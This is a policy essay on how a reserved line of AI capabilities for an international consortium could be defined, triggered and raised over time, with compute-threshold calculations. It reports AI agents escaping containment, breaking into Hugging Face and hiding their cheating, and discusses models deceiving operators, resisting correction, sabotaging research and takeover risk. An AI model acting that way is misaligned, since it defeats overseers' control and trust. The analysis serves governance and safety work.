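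A line that reserves only systems with all three properties would not cover robots and scientific tools, which is its main attraction. But it would also miss a narrow program for designing pathogens, which could be strong in intelligence alone. Aguirre's scheme might require a safety case before anyone released such a program, but it would not stop a company from training one.

### The precursor traits

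In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill does not provide for an international consortium, but if one were exempt from the ban, the bill's list of forbidden traits could serve as the list of capabilities reserved to it. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan 2026) gives the bill's two definitions of superintelligence: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

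The bill would also ban precursors to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, any one of six "precursor" traits would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. The first trait listed is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI R&D, and another is hacking past restrictions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

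Each condition MacAskill adds narrows what his line covers, whereas each trait added to the bill's list widens the ban. If the capacity to deceive is enough, the ban covers almost any chatbot, since even GPT-4 could write a convincing lie on request. The hacking trait also fits existing systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating. The self-modification trait is less clear. It might cover a coding agent that edits its own instructions, or only a model that retrains itself.

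Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs. But the sponsors say in their press release, quoted by Reason, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the first trait alone would ban the leading models of 2026. If the sponsors want those models to stay legal, this is a serious defect in a law with penalties of up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

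### Would the line already cover models in use?

The same question arises for MacAskill's phrase "meaningfully automate". AI already does a good deal of AI research. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

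If Anthropic's pace of progress doubles and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, the pace without AI would be less than 1.5 times the earlier one. By this rough calculation, AI would make Anthropic's progress more than a third faster, which most people would call meaningful. But the estimate applies to the whole company, with its staff and chips, and the same model might add much less elsewhere.

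Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) distinguishes between systems that help with research, by writing code or generating training data, and future systems that could handle the entire research cycle, from choosing a question to refining a new model. The phrase in MacAskill's rule could refer to either kind of system or to something in between.

| Reading of "meaningfully automate AI R&D" | Models of late 2026 that meet it |
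|---|---|
| Does useful parts of the work, such as writing code | Nearly every good general model, including open ones |
| Makes a leading laboratory's progress at least a third faster | Anthropic's best models and probably those of its closest rivals |
| Runs the whole cycle without people | Probably none in general use |

On either of the first two readings, no outsider could train a competitive general model above the compute threshold, so the rule would become the blanket ban that MacAskill wanted to avoid. On the last reading, the rule would leave all current models open, but it might take effect only after the feedback he fears had begun. The middle reading seems closest to his purpose, and it requires someone to set a number.

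#### Company thresholds

AI companies have tried to be more exact. Anthropic's 2025 policy had one threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one for a model that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the lower level was comparable to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At the higher level, AI would produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

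Thresholds like these could replace the word "meaningfully", but they are easier to check afterwards than in advance, because nobody can tell from an unfinished model whether it will double a company's pace. Anthropic's higher threshold also sounds close to the doubling METR found, though the two use different measures and base periods.

For biological weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic both set their lower threshold at substantially helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. OpenAI's higher threshold was helping experts create new threats, and Anthropic's was strengthening states' weapons programmes. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, both with extra safeguards because the companies could not rule out that these models had reached the lower threshold.

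A company that reaches one of its own thresholds adds safeguards and usually keeps selling the model. A reserved line with the same wording would take the model off the market. Reserving help with known biological weapons could therefore have removed products that the public has used since 2025. A line drawn only at help with new weapons would not affect those products, but it would give much less protection against amateurs.

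### Enforcing a vague line

A reader of MacAskill's note commented that it would be "rather difficult to draw a bright line" around AI that can do AI R&D, and asked for a definition. The note partly answers this by arguing that governments could enforce the rule without specifying exactly which capabilities it prohibits, just as they prosecute financial fraud although no law lists every way to commit it. Few companies could afford training runs above the threshold, so the project could watch each one closely. Whistleblowers would make it risky to evade the rule, and a company that got caught could lose the right to train models or see its managers jailed.

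Close supervision of a few large firms is realistic, and a regulator who talks to the same five companies every week can settle many unclear cases before they matter. But the comparison with fraud is weak support for the point it was meant to prove, because fraud generally requires deliberate deception, which an honest company can avoid without knowing the exact boundary. A company can unintentionally give a model research ability by making it better at programming.

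An honest business also loses little by staying well away from fraud. An AI company would lose more by staying well away from the prohibited ability to do AI R&D, because programming, one of the main things customers pay for, is very close to it. MacAskill expects companies to make large profits from AI that cannot do AI R&D, but each would want to train right up to the boundary, so its exact position would be in constant dispute.

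Fraud also leaves victims who complain, and a court can often order repayment. A laboratory that secretly uses a model to speed up its own research leaves no obvious victim, and no court can take back a model that has spread. Courts clarified the law of fraud over centuries of cases, but a reserved line would have to work in the first few.

### General models

A harder problem is that abilities overlap. MacAskill's list of helpful abilities includes forecasting, and a good forecaster has to analyse data, write programs and test one statistical model against another. Those are also most of the skills a machine learning researcher needs.

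Some abilities are easier to leave out of a model than others. A developer could omit detailed virology from the training text, probably without making an office assistant less useful. Omitting machine learning papers would be less effective, because a model that programs well and understands statistics could work out much of their content. Lines drawn by type of capability are therefore easiest to apply to pathogens and hardest to apply to AI R&D, the ability MacAskill most wants to reserve.

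Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which offers some protection against customers who want a weapon. Refusals don't prevent AI R&D, where the user to worry about is the developer itself, because its staff can use a version of the model without them.

### Adding an ability later

MacAskill acknowledges a risk in his approach that someone else might fine-tune a permitted model to give it a prohibited ability. He accepts that this may be too difficult to prevent, but thinks the benefits of helpful AI could justify a little more danger.

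One response is to count capabilities that a system nearly has. Sanders and Casar's summary of their US bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, extends the definition of superintelligence to a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the relevant capabilities, and Aguirre's definition of autonomy has a similar phrase. Neither defines "easily".

An agency could decide whether a model has a reserved ability by setting a budget of compute and time. Testers would get 10^23 FLOP and a few months to add the ability to each new model, and if they succeeded, the model would count as having it. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, that much compute costs about $70,000, which a criminal group could afford. A budget set as a share of the original training compute would be far too large. One percent of a 10^27 FLOP run is 10^25 FLOP, more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro,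 and with that much compute testers could add almost any ability.

Forethought's draft treaty already has a suitable standard, but only for the project's own models, which count as "secure" if nobody could realistically alter them into unsafe ones. The clause on outside developers has no such requirement. Extending the requirement to those developers would probably rule out open weights above the compute threshold, because a company can monitor how customers fine-tune a model kept on its own servers, but it can't do this once people can download the model.

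### Three successive lists

None of these proposals includes a second list to follow the first. The table gives an invented sequence in which the line moves once a year. It starts from MacAskill's two conditions and adds hacking from the US bill. The compute threshold falls each year to offset better methods, assuming that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months.

| | First list | Second list, after one year | Third list, after two years |
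|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs covered | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Above 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Hacking | Breaking into well-defended networks unaided | Open to all | Open to all |
| Chip design | Designing any major part of an AI chip | Designing a complete AI chip | Designing a complete AI chip |
| AI research | Carrying out experiments from a written plan | Unchanged | Choosing research questions and running the experiments |
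| Biological weapons | Helping a novice make a known weapon | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Hacking is the first capability to come off the list reserved to the international project, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and they can distribute a software repair within days. Vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute, so the limit on biological weapons capabilities stays where it is. The limit on AI research is the last to be raised because AI that does this research can help build more capable AI, which can then speed up the research further.

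Because the threshold falls before some abilities leave the list, a company could be allowed to build a model one year, barred from building it the next, and allowed again the year after. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4 took, and the model can carry out experiments from a written plan. The run is legal under the first list because it is below the threshold. A year later, a run of the same size is above the threshold, and only the consortium may build such a model. After another year, the ability is off the list and the company may build one again. There is a good reason for the stricter middle year, since better methods make the same run equivalent to about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP at the original efficiency, but the company would still find the changes hard to plan around.

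A mistake in the third list would be the most dangerous. Outsiders could then build models that carry out any experiment a person describes, so a few good researchers writing plans all day might automate most of a laboratory. If that happened, the agency could put the ability back on the list, but models that people had already downloaded would still have it.

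## What triggers a move of the line

The three invented lists change once a year, regardless of what anyone has learned in between. An agency could instead wait for evidence that the next level is safe before raising the line, or tie the line to something that changes without a decision, such as the capability of the best model in existence.

### Fixed dates

Suppose a treaty lets outsiders build models that score up to 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2027, 165 in 2028 and 170 in 2029. The line rises by 5 points on 1 January 2028 without any further decision, so the consortium cannot keep it low to protect its monopoly. A company can start a training run in autumn 2027 knowing that a model scoring up to 165 will be legal in January.

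If the consortium found in November 2027 that a model scoring 163 could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the line would still rise to 165 a few weeks later unless the member governments amended the treaty first. The schedule can also be too slow. If models scoring 170 turned out to be harmless, outsiders would still have to wait until 2029 to build them.

A calendar written in FLOP can permit more capability than planned if algorithms improve faster than expected, even when nobody learns anything new about safety. Suppose the line starts at 10^25 FLOP and the agency wants to double the permitted effective compute in the first year. It expects the compute needed for a given capability to halve every eight months, so it schedules a cut to 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed actually falls sixfold that year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, following the schedule raises the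 permitted effective compute to 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the starting level instead of twice.

The United States tried a partial calendar for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule, fixed how much advanced computing hardware most countries could import from 2025 to 2027, "to provide predictability". AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. The schedule ended before its three years were up, so a calendar provides predictability only if governments keep to it.

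### Safety cases

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that staff at a single AGI project run by the US government present a safety case before each major step. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The steps are starting pre-training, moving on to post-training, using the model inside the project, and giving it access to more systems, data or computing power. A board of technical experts would have to approve each step by a supermajority. If staff could not make the case, either because the model is unsafe or because nobody yet knows how to show that it is safe, the project would not proceed.

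These checkpoints control what the project itself may do next. A consortium could use the same procedure, and its safety cases would be the obvious evidence for raising the line for everyone else. Suppose the line is at 160 and the consortium's new model scores 165. The model passes every checkpoint and then helps the consortium's researchers for six months without a serious incident. The agency must then decide whether outsiders may build models at 165.

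Only some of the consortium's safety evidence applies to a company, because Hastings-Woodhouse defines a safety case as an argument about "a particular environment". The consortium's data centres may have no connection to the internet, and its staff can watch everything the model does, while a company has paying customers, ordinary security and competitors.

| What the consortium shows about its model at 165 | Does it hold for a company's model at 165? |
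|---|---|
| Skilled testers could not get it to help make a weapon | Probably, though models with equal scores can have unequal abilities |
| It did not deceive its operators or resist correction | Only if the company trained its model in much the same way |
| Monitors caught its harmful actions in time | Only if the company runs equally good monitors |
| Nobody stole it | No |

The consortium's experience with a model is a better basis for refusing to raise the line than for raising it. If the model does something dangerous despite the consortium's precautions, a similar model will probably be at least as dangerous in a company's hands. But the precautions may be the reason a model does nothing dangerous.

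The agency could ask for evidence gathered under conditions closer to those outside the project. The consortium could remove the safeguards from a copy of the model and let testers try to misuse it in a sealed facility. It could also offer the model to the public as an online service, while keeping the weights, and see what people attempt. Releasing the model in stages would give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards before the weights spread. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a similar reason for restricting exports of model weights but not online access.

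Neither experiment shows what a careless developer would do. The agency could find out by licensing two or three companies to train at the new level for a year under the rules that would later apply to all developers. The trial would expose the public to some of the risk the agency is trying to measure, but inspectors could closely watch so few companies.

#### What counts as compelling

Miotti's treaty requires "compelling evidence" for lifting its compute threshold, but that evidence presumably concerns the wrong developers, the agency's own staff. If the world's most careful laboratory showed that it could handle superintelligence, the compute limit would end for everyone. A separate article would still prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute, but inspectors would lose the limit they can check most easily. A better clause would require evidence that companies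 can build safely under the rules that would bind them once the threshold is lifted.

The evidence will often be inconclusive, and whether the line moves then depends on who has the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and notes that nobody claims evaluations can certify a model as safe. It contrasts two responses. Righetti looks for tests that would unambiguously persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with its help. Miotti and a co-author want developers to show that a model is safe. If both kinds of test are inconclusive, the line rises under Righetti's approach and stays where it is under Miotti's.

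Hastings-Woodhouse agrees with Miotti. She writes that full safety cases are not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and accepts that the project will therefore probably have to pause. A reserved line could then go years without being raised. Companies would meanwhile accumulate chips they could not use for larger training runs. The AI Futures Project warns that this unused compute, often called an overhang, could cause a very fast jump in capability if an international agreement collapsed.

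### A cap on assessed risk

In the long term, the same group would prefer to replace the yes-or-no judgment with a numerical cap on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely a company's work is to cause an existential catastrophe over an upcoming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require every company to stay below the cap, for example 1% a month.

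The 1% is only an illustration. The AI Futures Project supposes that, at full speed, it takes 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats the top human experts at virtually everything. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed, and at around 40% if the cap slows them while they stay ahead of China. The 1% presumably comes from that 40%. Three leading companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months, and a risk of 0.94% in each compounds to 40%.

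But the transition takes 18 months at full speed, and the cap is supposed to slow it down. If it took three years, a risk of 1% a month from each of three companies would add up to 66%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a cap of just under 0.5%. Under the same 1% cap, a consortium with no rivals at its level could keep the total to 17% over 18 months or 30% over three years. The group itself calls 1% enormously high, and compares it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

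To trigger a rise in the line, the risk cap would have to apply to the consortium and outsiders together. Suppose the cap is 1% a month, and the assessors estimate the risk at 0.5% from the consortium's work and 0.2% from all outside work. They expect that raising the line from 160 to 165 would increase the outside risk to 0.4%. The total would be 0.9%, so the line may rise. They expect that raising it to 170 would increase the outside risk to 0.8%. The total would then be 1.3%, so the agency would have to refuse unless the consortium made its own work safer.

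Nobody can estimate such risks to a tenth of a percentage point. If one assessor says 0.1% and another says 10%, the average is about 5%, and the line stays put mainly because of who was on the panel. The AI Futures Project admits that companies would press assessors for low figures, and that a hostile government could use the judgments to punish a company it disliked. It also notes that METR's existing report on company risks contains no numerical estimates. The project would relax the cap if China sped up, so a rival could loosen the rule by racing.

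A cap has the advantage of rewarding precautions directly. A company that switches to a safer but less efficient design lowers its assessed risk and can keep working, whereas under a calendar it would gain nothing from the switch.

### A fixed lag

An indexed line rises without anyone having to judge whether the next level is safe. One version, which the AI Futures Project also suggests, lets companies use a model in AI R&D only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, though the nine-month figure is a guess. The public would usually get a model before it began to speed up research. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Because the delay is fixed, it holds companies back more when AI is improving quickly. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can therefore accept the rule, since they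 would expect it to slow companies only a little.

A reserved line could use the same lag, letting outsiders build up to the level the consortium's best model had reached nine months earlier. Suppose the consortium finishes a model that scores 174, the record Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The agency confirms the score and records the date, and the line rises to 174 nine months later. By then the consortium should be about 10 points ahead again, if the frontier keeps advancing at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2024.

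The nine months help only if people use them, for instance to fix software flaws that the new model has found. The rule does not require this, and the line rises on schedule even if the consortium discovers in the eighth month that its model is dangerous. The original version is harder to enforce than the reserved line because auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI R&D.

### The best open-weight model

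The American export rule of January 2025 used a different index, the best open-weight model. It required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the model was weaker than the best open-weight one. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that someone with bad intentions would have no reason to steal a closed model if a stronger one was free to download. The exception covered no models at first, because no open model was known to have taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

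The rule describes the exception in two ways that don't quite match. The introduction exempts closed models that are "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The legal text exempts models trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one as capable as the best published model, with capability judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. Suppose it would take 2 × 10^26 operations to match the best open model, and a company has used 4 × 10^26 to train a weaker closed one. The introduction exempts the closed model, but the legal text does not. Under the legal text, the line would rise when someone published a stronger model and fall between releases as methods improved, until it reached 10^26 again.

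If the index set the reserved line, outsiders could build anything up to the level of the best open model. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 these models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, or 8 index points. With the frontier at 174, the line would be at about 166. If someone then published a model that scored 169, the line would rise to 169 once the agency confirmed the score. The line's position would also depend on the choice of test, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

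The open-weight index becomes circular once there is a consortium. If outsiders may not build above the line, they cannot lawfully publish a model that would raise it. The line would rise only if the consortium published a model above it, a country outside the treaty did, or someone broke the law. A thief who posted the consortium's weights online would immediately raise the line to the frontier. The agency could refuse to count illegal releases, but then it would be forbidding companies to build what anyone could download, which the exception was meant to avoid. The index is better for recognising that a limit has already failed than for planning increments.

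### A fraction of the largest run

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) studies thresholds that move with the largest training run so far. In one example, a regulator notes the largest model at the start of a three-month period, and extra reporting duties apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute.

If a reserved line were set at a tenth of the consortium's largest run, outsiders could use at most that much compute. A largest run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would put the line at 1.3 × 10^26. If the consortium completed a run five times as large a year later, the line would rise to 6.5 × 10^26. But if the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every eight months, the effective compute open to outsiders would have grown about 14-fold. An agency that wanted only fivefold growth would have to correct for efficiency, as with any other line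 in FLOP.

A relative threshold is attractive because the number of models above it should stay roughly stable. Kumar and Manning forecast the total compute available for AI, estimated how much of it would go into training released models, and divided that among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows cover all models released by the given date, and the last covers only those released that year.

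| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The forecast's accuracy is hard to judge. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, just inside the range for the end of 2025, but its list stops in the middle of that year. Only two of the models have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 would bring the count to three, at the bottom of the forecast range. Eight more have no compute estimate because their developers disclosed too little. The estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026 fits the forecast of about two models above 10^27 FLOP, but it is partly guesswork.

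Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models and omit models that developers never announce.

These forecasts also assume that anyone may build large models, so they give a rough idea of how many models outsiders would have to give up under a reserved line. That is about 81 by the end of 2028 for a line fixed at 10^26, or 15 a year for a line at a tenth of the largest run. The number stays steady under the relative line because older models fall below it as the frontier advances. Kumar and Manning caution that this makes sense only if a model's danger depends on its distance from the frontier. The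 danger that a model will help someone make a virus depends mostly on what the model can do.

### If the consortium stops, races or hides results

All these triggers except the calendar and the open-weight index rely on the consortium's conduct or on what it reports.

| Trigger | The consortium stops | The consortium races | The consortium hides results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The line keeps rising and may pass the consortium's best model | The line keeps its schedule and the gap widens | No direct effect |
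| Safety case | The line stays put for lack of new evidence | Hurried safety cases put pressure on the board | The line rises too early or too late, depending on what is missing |
| Risk cap | Outsiders get more of the allowance | The consortium uses up the allowance and blocks the next increment | Assessors underestimate the risk, so the line rises too early |
| Nine-month lag | The line reaches the consortium's level within nine months | The line rises just as fast, nine months later | The line stays too low |
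| Best open-weight model | No direct effect | No effect unless the weights leak | No direct effect |
| Tenth of the largest run | The number stays put, but better methods raise the permitted capability | The line jumps with each larger run | The line stays too low |

A lag works worst when the consortium pauses for a good reason, such as its latest model trying to escape. Nine months later, every company would be allowed to build an equally capable model. The treaty could prevent this by setting the line based only on models that have passed a safety case, or by suspending the countdown whenever the consortium pauses for safety.

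Under either index that follows the consortium, racing by the consortium is dangerous because the line rises with its progress, allowing outsiders to advance just as fast. A ceiling on the consortium would limit this. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, reserves models above 10^23 FLOP to a joint laboratory and prohibits everyone, including the laboratory, from going above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the lower line were tied to the laboratory's largest training run, the ceiling would eventually stop that line from rising too.

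If the line follows the consortium's progress with a lag, the consortium can prolong its monopoly by hiding a strong model. It can also protect its reputation by hiding an accident, which may let the line rise too soon. Inspectors therefore need its training records and incident reports as well as its published scores.

### Combining triggers

Because the triggers have different weaknesses, an agency could use one to limit another. It could set the new line at the lowest of three levels: the one scheduled for that date, the one the safety evidence supports, and the one the consortium had reached nine months before. Suppose the schedule for January 2028 allows 165, the consortium was at 168 the previous April, and the evidence covers models only up to 163. The line would then rise to 163. The schedule keeps the line from rising too fast if the consortium races ahead, the evidence requirement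 keeps it from rising on schedule to a level not shown to be safe, and the nine-month lag keeps outsiders from reaching a level the consortium has barely studied.

Any one warning should be enough to stop an increment. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to the project's leaders every quarter, after every set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on a specified list. Similar signals could serve as warnings for a reserved line.

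One such signal could be a sudden acceleration in AI progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold that a company crosses when its models improve at five times a baseline rate for at least three months. With a baseline of 14 index points a year, that means a gain of 17.5 points in three months, which would ordinarily take fifteen months. An agency would probably want to stop the increments well before that, so it would need a lower multiple.

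Requiring several conditions for every increment also gives opponents several ways to block it. The evidence may never be good enough, and an agency that fears blame can always ask for another study. Scheduled decision dates can reduce this delay without raising the line automatically. On each date, the agency would have to either approve the increment or publish what evidence was missing and what test would supply it.

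## How fast the line should rise

Even with a good trigger, an agency still has to choose how far the line moves. Suppose it wants the effective compute open to outsiders to grow by a factor g each year. Over the same year, better methods multiply what a given number of FLOP can do by 2^(12/h), where h is the halving time in months. The number in the rule therefore has to change each year by a factor of

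g ÷ 2^(12/h)

With a halving time of eight months, 2^(12/8) is about 2.8. An agency that wants permitted effective compute to grow fourfold a year can multiply the number by about 1.4 each year. If it wants permitted effective compute only to double, it has to cut the number to about 0.7 of the previous year's. The number stays the same only if permitted effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

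The table starts from a line at 10^25 FLOP. The two right-hand columns repeat the calculation with Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold fall each year (a halving time of 4.6 months). This estimate fits recent evidence better.

| Years since the start | Doubling each year, h = 8 months | Fourfold each year, h = 8 months | Doubling each year, h = 4.6 months | Fourfold each year, h = 4.6 months |
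|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 7.1 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^24 |

Fourfold growth in permitted capability raises the number to nearly six times its starting level with the longer halving time, but requires cutting it by almost nine-tenths with the shorter one. If methods improved sixfold a year, a timetable based on the rising column would let permitted effective compute grow about 44,000-fold in five years instead of about 1,000-fold.

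A line that rises slowly can also become unenforceable. If permitted effective compute doubles each year and h is 4.6 months, the FLOP limit drops below the floor for 16 unmonitored chips (about 2 × 10^23 FLOP) after about three and a half years.

*Takeoff speeds update* estimates that effective compute would grow about twelvefold a year without any limit. At g = 4, outsiders would need 1.8 years to match one year of unrestricted growth, and at g = 2 they would need 3.6 years. If scores on Epoch AI's index rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, the usual gain of 14 points a year would fall to about 8 at g = 4 and about 4 at g = 2.

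The choice of g also determines how far ahead the consortium gets. If the consortium starts level with outsiders and advances at the unrestricted pace while outsiders are held to fourfold growth, they fall about 16 months behind in three years. An agency that wants a constant lead has to limit the consortium's pace too, or let outsiders advance faster.

### Calls for a slower pace

OpenAI suggested a yearly limit on capability growth in 2023 but named no rate. Three years later, the idea had far more support inside the companies, but it still had no specific rate. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories include senior executives and want the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case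 one becomes necessary. Their stated reason, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, is that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research.

OpenAI backed the letter. In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said AI development may at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Sam Altman, its chief executive, made a similar point after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, saying society might need time to "harden" around some of the new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

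The letter is good evidence that people who build these systems think they may need a way to slow down, but weaker evidence that they would accept a particular rate, since signatories who want g to be 10 and those who want it to be 1 can both ask for the tools.

### The moving ceiling in AI 2040

The most detailed plan for a rising limit is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

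Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. From the early 2030s they let companies train stronger models under a "moving capabilities ceiling", which both countries raise at the same time and rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs spend the following years on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people want. Around 2040, if that work has succeeded, the governments hand some final powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, to AIs they have good reason to trust, and superintelligence follows.

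Under Plan A, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others keep training and selling models under the same capability ceiling, and no project has a monopoly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the group wants to keep any company or government from getting far ahead of what the public has. Companies must publish their research so that others can catch up. A consortium allowed to exceed the ceiling would conflict with that aim, but Plan A's schedule could still be used to set the line for developers outside the consortium.

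The plan also lets the world's stock of AI chips grow quickly while governments hold back dangerous new methods. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson quotes figures from the scenario in which the stock's computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then 1.3-fold to twofold a year from 2034 to 2040.

Plan A tries to make h very long. If methods stood still and the largest training runs grew with the stock of chips, g would be about 5 in the early 2030s, and the nominal line would also rise fivefold a year. If methods kept improving with a halving time of 16 months, the same rise in the nominal line would make g about 8. So even a plan for slowing down can allow rapid growth for a few years if growth starts well below the level where the plan would stop it.

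Change would still feel fast during the slowdown. In the scenario, economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, governments later cap it at about one doubling a year, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

### The risks of going too slowly

Alexander rejects setting g to 1, which would hold permitted capability still until somebody has solved alignment, mainly because agreements lapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine and the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If the AI agreement is also likely to fail eventually, the extra time it provides helps only if people use it before then.

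He also mentions that better chips and methods erode any limit, and that slowing AI prolongs other dangers that AI might help reduce, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He thinks this last consideration alone would justify a delay of decades but not centuries.

These arguments support a deadline more strongly than a particular g. If the agreement will probably last 15 years, the agency could raise the line steadily over that time, or hold it for ten years and raise it quickly over the last five. To choose between these schedules, the agency needs to know what happens outside its control while it waits.

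#### Hidden chips

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret government project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

The growth formula shows why the pace matters. Suppose a hidden project can train with 1.5% of the compute at the legal line, never gets more chips, and has all the latest methods. Its effective compute grows only as methods improve, while the legal line grows by g. The table shows how long the project needs to catch up with the line.

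| Growth in permitted effective compute | Catch-up time, h = 8 months | Catch-up time, h = 4.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 2.3 years |
| Doubling each year | 12 years | 3.8 years |
| Fourfold each year | Never | 10 years |

If the nominal line is rising, the hidden project never catches up, because the legal developers' extra hardware then outweighs the better methods that both can use. This is the best argument for Plan A's preference for hardware, since a hidden project can copy ideas from published papers but can't copy a data centre.

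A hidden project that only catches up with the line isn't yet a disaster, since its model is one that any company may lawfully build. It becomes dangerous if it continues past the line, where other companies may not follow. A consortium already working above the line would make this danger less likely, because the hidden project would have to overtake the consortium before it had any lead.

The 1.5% figure may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario by the same group, implies a world stock of about 18 million at the end of 2025. On that basis, even the low end of the smuggling estimate is 1.6% of the world's compute, and the median is 3.6%.

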